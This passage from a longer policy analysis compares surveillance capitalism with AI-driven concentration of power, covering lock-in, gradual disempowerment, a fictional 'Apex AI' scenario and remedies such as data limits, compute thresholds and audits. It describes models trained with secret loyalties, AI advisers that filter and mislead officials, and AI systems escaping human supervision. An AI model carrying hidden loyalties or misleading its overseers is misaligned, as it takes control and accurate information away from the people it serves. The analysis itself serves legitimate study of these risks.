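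Warnings would be little help if the bias were a secret loyalty, because nobody would know what to warn people about. Warnings could also do harm. In the ChatGPT experiment, the model argued for the view of most academic economists with people who disagreed, so the claim of bias made people less willing to accept what was probably good information. Someone who wanted to confuse the public could likewise accuse an honest adviser of bias.

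### How much influence each argument can assume

Zuboff is right that companies can change behaviour as well as predict it. The voting experiment is good evidence of this, and the advertising experiments suggest that even a crude guess about personality can increase sales. But these effects are small, and none of the evidence here suggests that a company can guarantee what a particular person will do. Doctorow's doubts about a "mind-control ray" therefore hold up well for targeted advertising. Chatbots have much larger effects, but these come mostly from training, instructions and the volume of information they can produce, so removing their access to personal profiles would probably reduce the effects only a little.

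The chatbot results are more useful to 80,000 Hours' argument, because someone trying to win a vote next week doesn't need an effect that lasts ten months. 80,000 Hours also accepts in its guide that people's defences may already be good, and that epistemic interference alone probably wouldn't lead to extreme power concentration. The experiments support its assumption that AI can outperform skilled persuaders in writing, but they do not show that AI could manipulate a politician who has expert staff and hears from rival lobbyists, or that a biased assistant could keep a whole public from noticing a seizure of power.

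Companies can keep secrets without persuading anyone, and they already keep many. Anthropic, for example, removed evidence from METR's assessment. Facebook altered people's feeds in an experiment in 2012, and those people had no way of knowing about it until the researchers published their results more than two years later.

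## What would make either kind of power permanent

A company can keep its power for decades without that power being permanent. An arrangement is entrenched if it is hard to undo, perhaps because people depend on it or because those who benefit will fight for it. It is locked in if opponents can no longer change it at all. It took a civil war to end slavery in the United States, so slavery there was entrenched but not locked in.

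Other writers define lock-in more broadly or more narrowly. Under one definition in *What is lock-in?*, a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. That would include a constitution that lasts because people like it, which is no danger to anyone. The physicist Jess Riedel defines lock-in as a single AI-based decision-maker standing above everyone else in the world, with values that never change. That would exclude a ruler whom opponents could not remove if other countries remained independent, though such a ruler would still be alarming.

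### How long an order survives

Small differences in the yearly chance of collapse compound over time. A hypothetical political order with a 2 per cent chance of collapsing in any given year has about a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century (0.98¹⁰⁰) and about a 2 in a billion chance of lasting a thousand years. If the yearly chance of collapse were 0.01 per cent, the order would have a 99 per cent chance of lasting a century and a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

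Reducing the risk that far is hard because a regime can collapse in several ways. Suppose the 2 per cent consists of four equal risks: a struggle after the ruler's death, a rebellion by soldiers or officials, a popular uprising, and defeat by a foreign power. If technology removed three of them, the regime would still face a risk of half of 1 per cent a year. It would have a 61 per cent chance of surviving a century and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years. Anyone who predicts lock-in therefore has to show that AI would remove nearly every threat to a regime.

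Long survival is also weak evidence of permanence. Google has sold advertisements since 2000, but a business with a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year would still have had a 59 per cent chance of lasting those 26 years.

### How AI could keep a regime in power

Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, suggested that transformative AI might lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he named this idea, called lock-in, as a weak point of his case. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and said that it lacked an in-depth technical report, although he had linked to some informal notes by Riedel.

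Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman made a fuller argument in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any mental task a person can. Finnveden later co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, so the two works are not fully independent.

Regimes often change because a dictator dies and the heir wants something else, or because each generation of officials reads the same rules differently. A regime could avoid this by training an AI system to pursue its aims and storing copies of it as digital data. If one of a hundred copies became corrupted, comparing it with the others would expose the error. When a new problem arose, the regime could ask an unaltered copy what its founders would have wanted.

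AI systems could also do the work of police, soldiers and officials, who might otherwise turn against the regime. The remaining threat would be an outside rival. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an AI-run institution together and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its aims for millions of years. They do not claim that anyone will do this.

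The claim about storage is the strongest part of the argument, since computers already correct errors this way. It is much less certain that anyone can build AI that reliably pursues a given set of aims in circumstances nobody foresaw. Exact copies of a system share its flaws, so a regime's entire army might fail at once. The founders could also quarrel, or change their minds while they could still alter the system. As long as two great powers have comparable AI, each has an outside rival.

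Rose Hadshar adds in a guide for 80,000 Hours that strikes and uprisings would achieve little once machines did all economic and military work, so people under such a regime might have even less power to overturn it than disenfranchised groups had in the past.

Workers have more power when their employer cannot replace them, as two disputes involving American air traffic controllers show. When more than 11,000 controllers went on strike in 1981, President Reagan dismissed them, and supervisors and military controllers kept many flights running. In January 2019, during a government shutdown, the absence of about ten controllers halted flights into LaGuardia airport in New York, and the shutdown ended the same day. In an economy that was 99 per cent automated, the few technicians who could not be replaced might likewise have great power, though a regime that understood this would try to automate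 their jobs first. Hadshar's conclusion is convincing for complete automation, but less so for the period before it.

### What keeps surveillance capitalism in place

Surveillance capitalism has no equivalent of a machine army, but Zuboff attributes its staying power partly to what she calls "no exit". Most ways of taking part in economic, political and social life now depend on a few companies' services, so leaving them is difficult. A parent whose child's school posts its notices only on Facebook has a practical reason to stay on it. People also come to see the arrangement as inevitable. Zuboff draws on the sociological idea that an institution is most secure when daily routine sustains it without anyone having to fight for it.

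Governments have their own reasons to leave the companies alone. Zuboff argues that both democratic and authoritarian states depend on these companies to collect and analyse data about whole populations. A security agency that gets location records from a company would lose a source of information if the company stopped collecting them.

Secrecy and unequal knowledge make the system harder to challenge. In a New York Times essay, Zuboff (2020) wrote that surveillance capitalists control "the science and the scientists, the secrets and the truth". A company that holds the records of its own conduct can decide which outsiders may study them. In August 2021, for example, Facebook cut off researchers at New York University who were investigating how political advertisers chose their audiences.

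The companies have also benefited from lawmakers' reluctance to act. The same essay describes a 1997 debate at the US Federal Trade Commission, where technology executives claimed they could regulate themselves and a commissioner asked where to draw the line. Zuboff says nobody ever drew it. At a Harvard panel that Yoder reported on, she traced the principle that the private sector must lead from the Clinton administration's 1997 policy paper on the internet to recent executive orders.

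These advantages make the business hard to dislodge, but they offer little protection against a determined and powerful opponent. In 2021 Apple, with no government involved, began requiring apps to ask iPhone users for permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. Meta expected the change to cost it about $10 billion in revenue the following year.

### Whether law could still undo it

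Zuboff thinks democracies can still abolish surveillance capitalism, because they have the legitimate authority to make laws and the power to enforce them. She also thinks an institution is weaker once it has to defend itself openly. On that view, heavy lobbying is a sign that the companies feel threatened. But lobbying often succeeds, so it may equally show their strength.

The enforcement record supports her on power. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion and change its products, which shows that it is still subject to law. Europe's privacy rules also seem to have had some effect, though Zuboff dismissed the improvement as "not nearly better enough" in The Irish Times' *‘Privacy has been extinguished. It is now a zombie’* (2023). No large democracy has tried the abolition she wants, so nobody knows whether the companies could prevent it.

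Some of the damage to privacy would outlast a ban, and it might be permanent even after the companies lost their power. A government can order companies to delete their records, but it cannot be sure of finding every copy that a data broker has sold. Old searches lose most of their commercial value as people's habits change, but a genetic profile can identify someone for life.

Under Zuboff's theory, surveillance capitalism could become permanent. She describes it and democracy as rival orders, only one of which can survive. If the companies weaken democracy enough, they will also weaken the only force she thinks can legitimately remove them. At Harvard she pointed out that the share of the world's people living in democracies fell from 51 per cent in 2004 to 28 per cent in 2024, and concluded, "This is causality."

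The figures do not establish that. They resemble those of V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that no longer classes India as a democracy. India has about 18 per cent of the world's people, so reclassifying it could account for most of the fall. Social media may have contributed to India's democratic decline, but the percentages can't separate its effect from those of religious conflict, party politics and a popular leader.

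The end of democracy would not necessarily secure the companies' position either. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the financial technology company Ant Group from going public, days before what would have been the largest public share offering in history. Authoritarian governments can also subdue companies, and may then take over their data. Zuboff fears a fusion of state and corporate surveillance. Such a fusion would be harder for citizens to undo than Google's advertising business, but its power would rest on police and courts as well as on data.

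### The case for a single danger

Some people who want the ethics and safety camps to unite argue that both are worried about the same decision-makers. In their view, a few companies decide what to build and impose the risks on everyone else, so it matters little whether their systems are crude pattern-matchers or close to superhuman. Either way, the remedy would begin with public control over the companies. This is a good reason for a political alliance but a weaker reason to think that the dangers are the same, because one company can do harm in unrelated ways. If a chemical manufacturer poisons a river and fixes its prices, for example, cleaning the river will not lower the prices.

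Shakeel Hashim made a more practical argument in Transformer, describing the technology industry's lobbyists as the common opponent. He cited a Corporate Europe Observatory investigation, which found that two-thirds of the meetings members of the European Parliament held about AI in 2023 were with companies or trade associations. Meta sent policymakers 134 pages of suggestions for rewriting the EU's AI Act. Hashim also noted that Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, urged people to concentrate on current problems instead of "speculative future risks". This suited Meta, which would rather have its critics argue with each other. The Act still passed with support from both camps, so the industry's influence had limits.

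The two dangers may also have a common origin. In a 2026 book, the subject of Tech Policy Press' *How to Confront the Threat of AI Dictatorship*, Matthias Pfeffer, Jürgen Pfeffer and Paul Nemitz blame today's concentrations of wealth and power on three decades of weak regulation. This explanation fits Google and Meta well but is a weaker fit for Anthropic, which began only in 2021, though it has relied on money and computers from older firms that grew up in those decades.

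In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) connects the dangers through their effects. An existential risk is one that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Most writers have pictured a decisive event, such as a takeover by a superhuman AI. Kasirzadeh adds what she calls accumulative risk, in which smaller harms gradually make society more fragile until an otherwise manageable shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares these harms to greenhouse gas emissions, which do little damage individually but a great deal together.

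In her illustration, set in 2040, fabricated evidence and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals have turned household devices into networks that attack power grids. Mass surveillance has made people cautious about what they say and less trusting of government. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to manage. For instance, people who trust nobody may ignore true warnings about an attack.

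Kasirzadeh's story gives the ethics camp's concerns a place in arguments about catastrophe, but it ends in collapse, while lock-in requires a regime that works well enough to stay in control. A surveillance business that destroyed the society around it would also lose its customers. Both outcomes might be irreversible, but they would need different safeguards. Backup power stations, for example, protect against a collapse but don't help remove a tyrant.

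*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could permanently lose influence over institutions without a collapse or a plot. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote or boycott a company. They also do so without trying, because institutions need human work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. People can buy coffee because someone pays them to work, and businesses supply it because people can pay. If AI did the work, wages would shrink, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want.

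Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing AI companies and distributing the money to the public could give the state power over its citizens, because they would depend on its payments while it no longer needed their taxes. Companies could still use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. No one would have to seize power for this to happen, since each company or ministry would only be adopting AI that worked better than its human staff.

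Kulveit and colleagues come closest to Zuboff's complaint when they point out that recommendation algorithms and constant experiments on users have already made online content more addictive. If institutions reward an outcome that is bad for people, more capable AI will pursue it more effectively. An advertising company that profits when users cannot put down their phones already has such an incentive.

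Their worst case, however, differs from power concentration as 80,000 Hours describes it. Control might pass to AI systems that work too quickly for anyone to supervise, leaving executives as powerless as everyone else. Executives who fear that outcome have a selfish reason to help prevent it, which they would lack if they expected to end up in charge.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that in both gradual accounts, harmful changes reinforce each other but society has few ways to push back. Jedlička thinks people will react to what they expect from AI as well as to what it has already done, much as depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Workers who expected to lose their jobs might organise years before any machine could replace them, which could produce a political upheaval before transformative AI arrived.

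The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and they propose ways to measure and limit it. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries. But both give more attention to the forces that make matters worse, and a long process gives opponents more chances to interrupt it. Opposition might also do harm, because a government frightened of unrest could respond with surveillance and automated policing that would make later resistance harder.

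### Google and Apex AI

The strongest argument that these are two separate dangers is that Google's advertising business depends on the public, while the owners of a large enough AI workforce might not.

Hadshar's guide illustrates the second danger with a fictional American company called Apex AI. In 2029 Apex develops AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The American government, afraid of China, puts all the country's AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its rival Paradox AI, which would give the new company 60 per cent of the compute used for American AI. The proposal fails after the council's economic models predict disaster.

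By 2035 the American economy has tripled in size. Apex's and Paradox's systems write most of the council's proposals, assess the options and filter the information that other members receive. The executives could seize control openly, but they already get the decisions they want.

| Test | Google's advertising business | Apex AI (fictional, by 2035) |
|---|---|---|
| What gives it power | Records of behaviour, widely used services and money from advertisers | The strongest AI, large amounts of compute and control of the council's computer systems |
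| How it uses that power | Sells advertising space, decides what people see first and sets terms for websites | Drafts government decisions, advises the people who make them and filters what they know |
| Whose cooperation it needs | Users, advertisers, websites, phone makers and staff | Its own executives and their partners at Paradox, with few workers or voters |
| What could undo it | Legislation, court orders, a better way to find information or a fall in advertising | A foreign rival with equal AI, a split among the executives or a failure of its own systems |

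Google has to pay heavily for other companies' cooperation. In 2022 it paid Apple about $20 billion to remain the default search engine in Safari and for related arrangements. A company with secure control over its users would not have had to pay so much to reach them.

Apex is much harder to remove by 2035, but the story depends on convenient events. Chinese developers are months behind in 2029, yet six years later every other country's economy has stagnated, and the guide does not explain how China lost its place. The council's other six members could also have outvoted Apex before they came to depend on its advice. A scenario can show how the parts of an argument might fit together, but it is not evidence that they will. Even in 2035, Apex has not quite achieved lock-in, because other nations still exist and its executives can still die or fall out.

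### Where the dangers meet and part

The two dangers overlap most in control over knowledge. Zuboff reduces the politics of the digital age to a series of questions, ending with "Who decides who decides who knows?" In Hadshar's scenario, the answer is Apex, whose advisers can mislead the public because nobody outside the company has good enough tools to check them. Google has much less control over what people know, but it too can rank information by methods that outsiders cannot inspect. In both cases, secrecy delays opposition while the company becomes harder to do without.

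Data extraction could also help a regime keep power permanently by making rebels easier to detect. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, relied on people to read letters and listen to calls. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 people, and about twice as many informants. AI could do this work using records that companies had already collected for advertising, which could let a government stop a protest before it began. The records and the AI would each be less useful for finding potential opponents without the other.

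The stock of data is not essential, however, because a government with capable AI and control of the telephone network could start collecting its own records. Advertising companies make mass surveillance cheaper and quicker to set up, which matters most if the regime has little time before opponents organise.

The two kinds of power would differ most if AI replaced most human labour. Advertisers pay to reach people because those people have money to spend, and most people get their money from work. Unless governments or AI companies gave the unemployed enough money to remain good customers, predictions about what they might buy would lose much of their value. Apex could then become stronger as Google's advertising business declined. Surveillance might continue, but its purpose would be to keep people from resisting, and the AI's owners would have little reason to care what people bought.

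## What limits on data and compute would change

A law that ended the trade in personal data would badly damage Google's advertising business but do very little to the fictional Apex AI, whose power comes from compute and control of a government's advisers. A cap on compute would have roughly the opposite effect. Other proposals would change who owns the technology companies, or how AI developers run themselves. Some of these remedies are already law, usually in a mild form, and others exist only as drafts.

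### Limits on data

Data minimisation means collecting only the data needed for a stated purpose. Europe's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has required it since 2018. A strict regulator would let the search engine use the query from the woman with the sore knee to answer her, and perhaps to improve its results, but not to build a profile of her. Minimisation therefore limits behavioural surplus, and it is the existing rule closest to what Zuboff wants. Its weakness is that the company defines the purpose. A company that says it is "personalising your experience" can claim to need almost any data, and the regulator then has to dispute each item.

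Bans on targeted advertising are meant to remove the reason for collecting the data. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from using profiles to target advertisements at children, or at anyone on the basis of sensitive data such as religion or health. In 2022 some members of the US Congress proposed a much broader ban, which did not pass. It would still have let advertisers target people by town or match an advertisement to the page it appears on. A broad ban would take power and income from advertising companies and data brokers, but it would hardly affect Anthropic, which sells no advertisements. Insurers, employers and governments would still want to buy personal data.

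Regulators can also order a company to delete a model that it built from data it had no right to use. The US Federal Trade Commission did this in 2021 to Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. A fine would have let Everalbum keep the technology. European data protection authorities said in a joint 2024 opinion that they could order the deletion of an unlawfully developed AI model.

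A frontier model would be a much harder case. It may have learned from the writing of hundreds of millions of people, and a regulator would have to destroy a product that many businesses rely on, even though only part of its training data was unlawful. By the time the litigation ended, the developer would probably have a newer model, perhaps one trained on the old model's outputs. If the old model was open-weight, nobody could find every copy.

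### Europe's revision of its data law

The EU is now considering looser rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The European Parliament paper *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* explains that data stripped of names would no longer count as personal for a company that had no means of identifying the people described. Companies could also rely on "legitimate interest" to train and run AI with personal data. Legitimate interest is one of the GDPR's grounds for using data without consent, and it requires a company to have a good reason, to need the data and not to override the interests of the people concerned.

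In May 2026 the Cypriot government, which was then chairing the talks among member states, circulated a draft that removed the AI provision, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The provision was back in the text by 21 October, when the member states agreed on a position under Irish chairmanship. But they kept the existing definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

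They also rejected the one proposal that privacy groups had liked, which would have let people refuse tracking once, in their browser, instead of on every website. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the member states would instead lengthen the list of purposes for which a website can track visitors without asking. None of this is law yet, and the final negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. A separate package of changes to the EU's AI rules moved faster, and the member states gave it final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

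The privacy group noyb calls the AI provision "digital expropriation", which is close to Zuboff's "digital dispossession". noyb's founder, Max Schrems, argues in *AI* (2026) that under the provision, companies' profits would typically outweigh people's right to privacy. The provision would cover old chats and posts, including those of people who have never used an AI product. People could still object to the use of their data, but noyb points out that the GDPR already gives them that right, and only in certain cases.

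For the largest companies, the practical change may be smaller than this suggests. Meta already argues that legitimate interest allows it to train AI on Europeans' public posts, as Euronews' *Most Europeans don't trust Big Tech with their data* (2026) notes, so the amendment would mostly remove legal doubt. A stricter text would not slow a frontier developer much either, because detailed records of individuals add so little to a model's capabilities. Under the amendment, people stand to lose a say in what happens to their words, which matters a great deal in Zuboff's argument but hardly at all in Forethought's.

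### Breaking up companies, connecting them and competing with them

Structural separation bars a company from owning two businesses that strengthen each other. If a cloud provider could not own a stake in an AI developer, it would have less reason to favour that developer's models. Brennan and colleagues welcomed the US government's attempt to split off Google's browser and advertising technology business, and counted the cases against Google and Meta as major legal victories. Those victories were less complete than they appeared in June 2025, since Google kept Chrome and, in November 2025, a judge rejected the government's claim that Meta held an illegal monopoly.

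The judge in the Google search case chose a different remedy and ordered the company to share part of its search index and some records of users' behaviour with competitors. This could help a new search engine, which could learn from clicks made on Google. But a remedy for monopoly can also give more companies the kind of records that Zuboff wants companies to stop collecting. A regulator who cares about both problems has to decide how much detail Google should remove before sharing the data, and each deletion makes the data less useful to competitors.

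Interoperability rules make rival services work together. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Meta's WhatsApp to exchange messages with smaller services that request it, so that people could leave WhatsApp without losing touch with their friends. For AI, a similar rule might let users move a chatbot's memories of them to a competitor. Such rules address what Zuboff calls "no exit" by reducing a company's hold over its customers, but they would not constrain a developer that kept its strongest model to itself.

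Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders want governments to tax AI computation and to support Public AI, meaning models developed under public control for public benefit. Their essay *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* puts American companies' spending on data centres this year at about three-quarters of a trillion dollars. A public project is unlikely to match that, but it might not have to, since open-weight developers with far less money trail the leaders by only a few months. Even if a public model never led the field, it could give people a second opinion that no company had biased. But it would not stop a company from secretly using a better model, and a government could bias the public model too.

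### Compute thresholds in law

Several laws now use training compute to decide which developers have special duties, but they do not limit how much compute anyone can use. Legislators chose compute partly because a developer can calculate it before training begins, whereas capability test results come later.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, which the Act presumes to pose a systemic risk, and of others that the Commission selects | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft |
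| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties falling on those whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the same revenue test | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
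| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, as in the other two states | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the fine for a first violation in New York can reach $1 million. That is about eight minutes of revenue for Anthropic, which takes in $65 billion a year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as the first that any American state has required. The audits may influence companies more than the fines do, because an auditor's published criticism is harder to ignore.

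Anthropic's statement that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations poses a problem for the three states' rules. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, agrees that a test of 10²⁶ operations alone would miss some capable models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that an incident connected with Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had already fallen outside the rules because they relied on the threshold. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ instead.

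Other legal tests still cover some of these models. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations falls below California's threshold but above Europe's. The European Commission can also add a model to its list for other reasons, including how many businesses use it. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training, so a model that its developer keeps improving may eventually cross the threshold. A company becomes a frontier developer under California's law once it has trained one model with more than 10²⁶ operations, which Anthropic may have done with its largest models. But several of the law's duties apply to particular models, so a frontier developer could still release a strong model below the threshold without publishing the report required for a frontier model.

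Under California's law, a company whose models were all trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would owe nothing, however much it earned. The law's revenue threshold of $500 million a year, which Anthropic far exceeds, only decides which frontier developers have the heavier duties.

Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations would help for a while. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model with only 10²⁵ operations after roughly 15 months, and the new threshold would then work no better than the old one had. Legislators can revise the figure every year or add tests of what models can do, but compute was attractive because it avoided the delay that such tests bring.

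A more basic problem is that these laws are mainly aimed at a different danger from concentrated power. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, through a weapon, a cyberattack or a similar route. Anthropic's draft for a federal law uses almost the same thresholds, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). But a company could build a secret loyalty into a government's AI advisers without physically harming anyone. So the laws require frontier developers to plan for mass casualties, but mostly leave the prevention of coups to the constitution.

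### Licences, caps and pauses

A licensing law would require developers to get permission before training or releasing a model, as drug companies must before selling a medicine. Anthropic's draft would create part of such a system by letting the government block the most dangerous models. A cap would limit the size of training runs or stocks of chips, and a pause would temporarily set that limit at or near current levels.

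The strongest proposal before Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would restrain every American frontier developer at once, but not Chinese developers. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. This objection is more to the drafting than to the aim. A broad list of precursor traits would cover ordinary products, while developers could design around a narrow one.

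*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests a milder way to slow development: companies would keep their chips but use fewer of them for research that makes AI more capable. A company would log every job on its computers, recording the chip-hours, the model and the person responsible. Software and human reviewers would then sort the jobs by purpose. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In the paper's example, a company cuts the share of its compute spent on capabilities from 66 per cent to 20 per cent, and uses 51 per cent to serve customers.

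Dean and Larsen acknowledge that executives could cheat by describing capabilities research as safety research, or by renting computers from someone else and leaving them out of the log. They think their basic scheme could not withstand such cheating, but estimate that stronger audits could hold the error to about 6 per cent. For a company with a million chips, that would still be 60,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks at the rate assumed earlier. The scheme also has little to do with Zuboff's complaint or AI Now's, since a company that moved half its compute into serving the public might end up with more customers and more of their data.

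Inspectors can enforce compute limits only if they can find the computers. On LessWrong, backslashN describes a proposal called Plan A, under which researchers could safely publish better training methods because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. Anthropic's figures weaken that assumption, because a run of 10²⁵ operations would take only 10,000 chips about a month, or 3,000 chips a little over three months. If a dangerous model eventually needs no more than that, inspectors will have to keep track of far more sites, including some at universities and ordinary businesses.

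Local opposition is also a crude limit on compute. Schneier and Sanders find that campaigns against data centres do best against speculative projects that might have failed anyway. After officials in Saline, a Michigan township of 3,000 people, voted against a data centre for OpenAI and Oracle, the developers sued and forced a settlement that let them build it. Such campaigns may therefore slow small companies more than large ones.

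### Safeguards inside developers

The remedies most directly aimed at coups are rules for how developers train and share their models. Forethought's researchers want each model's specification, the document that describes how it should behave, to require it to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. AI systems that do research would also refuse to insert secret loyalties or bypass security. The reasoning is that a human engineer can refuse an illegitimate order, so software that replaces the engineer should be able to refuse too.

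A chief executive could order someone to remove the rule. Forethought therefore wants security strong enough to stop senior executives from getting at models without safeguards. This might mean that starting a training run or changing its instructions would require approval from several people who report to different managers. The arrangement fails if the approvers all want the same thing, or if the executive can replace them.

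Audits for secret loyalties would cover a model's training data and code as well as its behaviour. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, checks of the data found tampering that outside tests missed, which is a good reason to look beyond behaviour. But the auditors would need access to a developer's most valuable secrets. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to its account of its measurements. The offer is serious but voluntary, and it would be less useful if Anthropic kept important evidence out of the published results, as it did with METR's.

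Forethought also asks developers to share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups, so that nobody has exclusive access. A legislature could use them to examine a president's plans, and a rival company could use them to look for hidden loyalties. Wider access also makes it more likely that someone will misuse a model or let it be stolen. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup. If Davidson is right that 10 per cent of an army might be enough, the share any one person may command would have to be small.

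Whistleblowers can expose a company that breaks its own rules. SB 53 protects staff who work on safety if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act. A researcher who reported a secret loyalty might not be protected, because it might not count as either. The protection also becomes less useful as a company replaces its staff with obedient AI systems, because fewer people are left to report wrongdoing.

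Forethought's researchers admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards while seizing power. They argue that some, such as government oversight, would be beyond the leader's reach, and that a person who never sees a clear opportunity to seize power may never think of trying. This is plausible for a chief executive with a comfortable life. The safeguards offer less protection against a head of state who already intends to stay in office, since the government is supposed to enforce several of them.

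### A company that loses its data, then half its compute

Suppose a company has a billion users, the best model and a million AI chips. As in Dean and Larsen's first illustration, it uses 660,000 chips to make AI more capable and 190,000 to serve customers, while the other 150,000 are used for other purposes or sit idle. A court first orders the company to delete all the personal data it holds and to use each new request only to answer it. Later, a regulator takes away half its chips.

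| Power | After losing its personal data | After also losing half its compute |
|---|---|---|
| Selling advertisements | Only advertisements that match the current request | The same, perhaps for fewer users |
| Choosing which voters to remind | Mostly gone | Mostly gone |
| Influencing a billion people through advice | Almost unchanged | Remains, unless the company has to ration its service |
| Staying ahead of competitors | Almost unchanged at first | In doubt if competitors keep their chips |
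| Replacing workers with AI | Unchanged | About half as many AI workers |
| Building in a secret loyalty | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Losing personal data would remove much of what Zuboff objects to. The company could no longer pick out people who were anxious or in debt, or give a government a ready-made list of its critics. It would probably earn less from advertising and so buy fewer chips. But its existing model would be just as capable. The model could still favour the company's interests in every answer and, judging by the British experiments, would be almost as persuasive without personal information.

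The effect of the second loss depends on what the company gives up. If it keeps serving every customer and protects its other work, it has only 160,000 chips left for research, a cut of about three-quarters. If it shuts out its customers instead, it can keep 350,000 chips on research and will have the best model to itself. A company that wanted power more than income might well choose this. A cap on total compute could therefore encourage exclusive access, unless it came with a rule about how companies divide their remaining compute.

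The lead may not last long in either case. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the company would need almost five months of progress to make up for halving the compute in a training run, and its competitors may be only three months behind. But if the regulator halved every company's compute, their order might stay the same. Even with half its compute, the company would still have 2.5 million AI workers by Forethought's lowest estimate.

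Limits on data or compute would leave the existing model in place. Someone who had already given it a hidden loyalty would need only enough chips to run it in the right offices. Only audits, or a second AI adviser from a different developer, would help against the hidden loyalty.

### Limits that protect the strong

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised the Trump administration, objects that Anthropic's draft law would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) traces the dispute to the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A rough calculation supports him on the cost. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of that size costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can raise. A run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about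 $140 million.

McCandlish replies that the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. Both men can be right, since Anthropic might have more models to report on and still find the work much easier to pay for than a company with 30 employees would. Exempting companies below a minimum revenue, as California does, would spare the start-up, but it would also spare a small company that had built something dangerous, so legislators have to decide which mistake they would rather make. Licensing makes the problem worse, because a six-month delay inconveniences a rich developer but may put a poor one out of business.

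Data limits can help large companies too. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites as the GDPR came into force in 2018. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 per cent for European visitors. They mostly dropped smaller suppliers, so the market became 17 per cent more concentrated and Google and Facebook gained share. The overall increase in concentration had faded by the end of the year, but it persisted among advertising suppliers.

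Schrems argues the opposite about the Digital Omnibus, saying that looser rules will mainly benefit the companies that have already collected enormous amounts of data. The two findings are compatible. A rule against new collection makes existing data scarcer without restricting it, and permission to reuse old data helps whoever has the most, so both favour Google. A limit that applied equally to stored data and required companies to delete what they no longer needed would avoid this, but regulators find that kind of limit the hardest to check.

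### The dispute over open weights

Supporters of open-weight models see them as the simplest protection against exclusive access, because a developer cannot recall a published model. Competitors can build on the model, and researchers can examine it without asking permission. If a government banned the publication of strong models, everyone who now uses Kimi or GLM would have to buy access from a company that could change its terms. The ban would therefore strengthen the developers that both AI Now and 80,000 Hours worry about.

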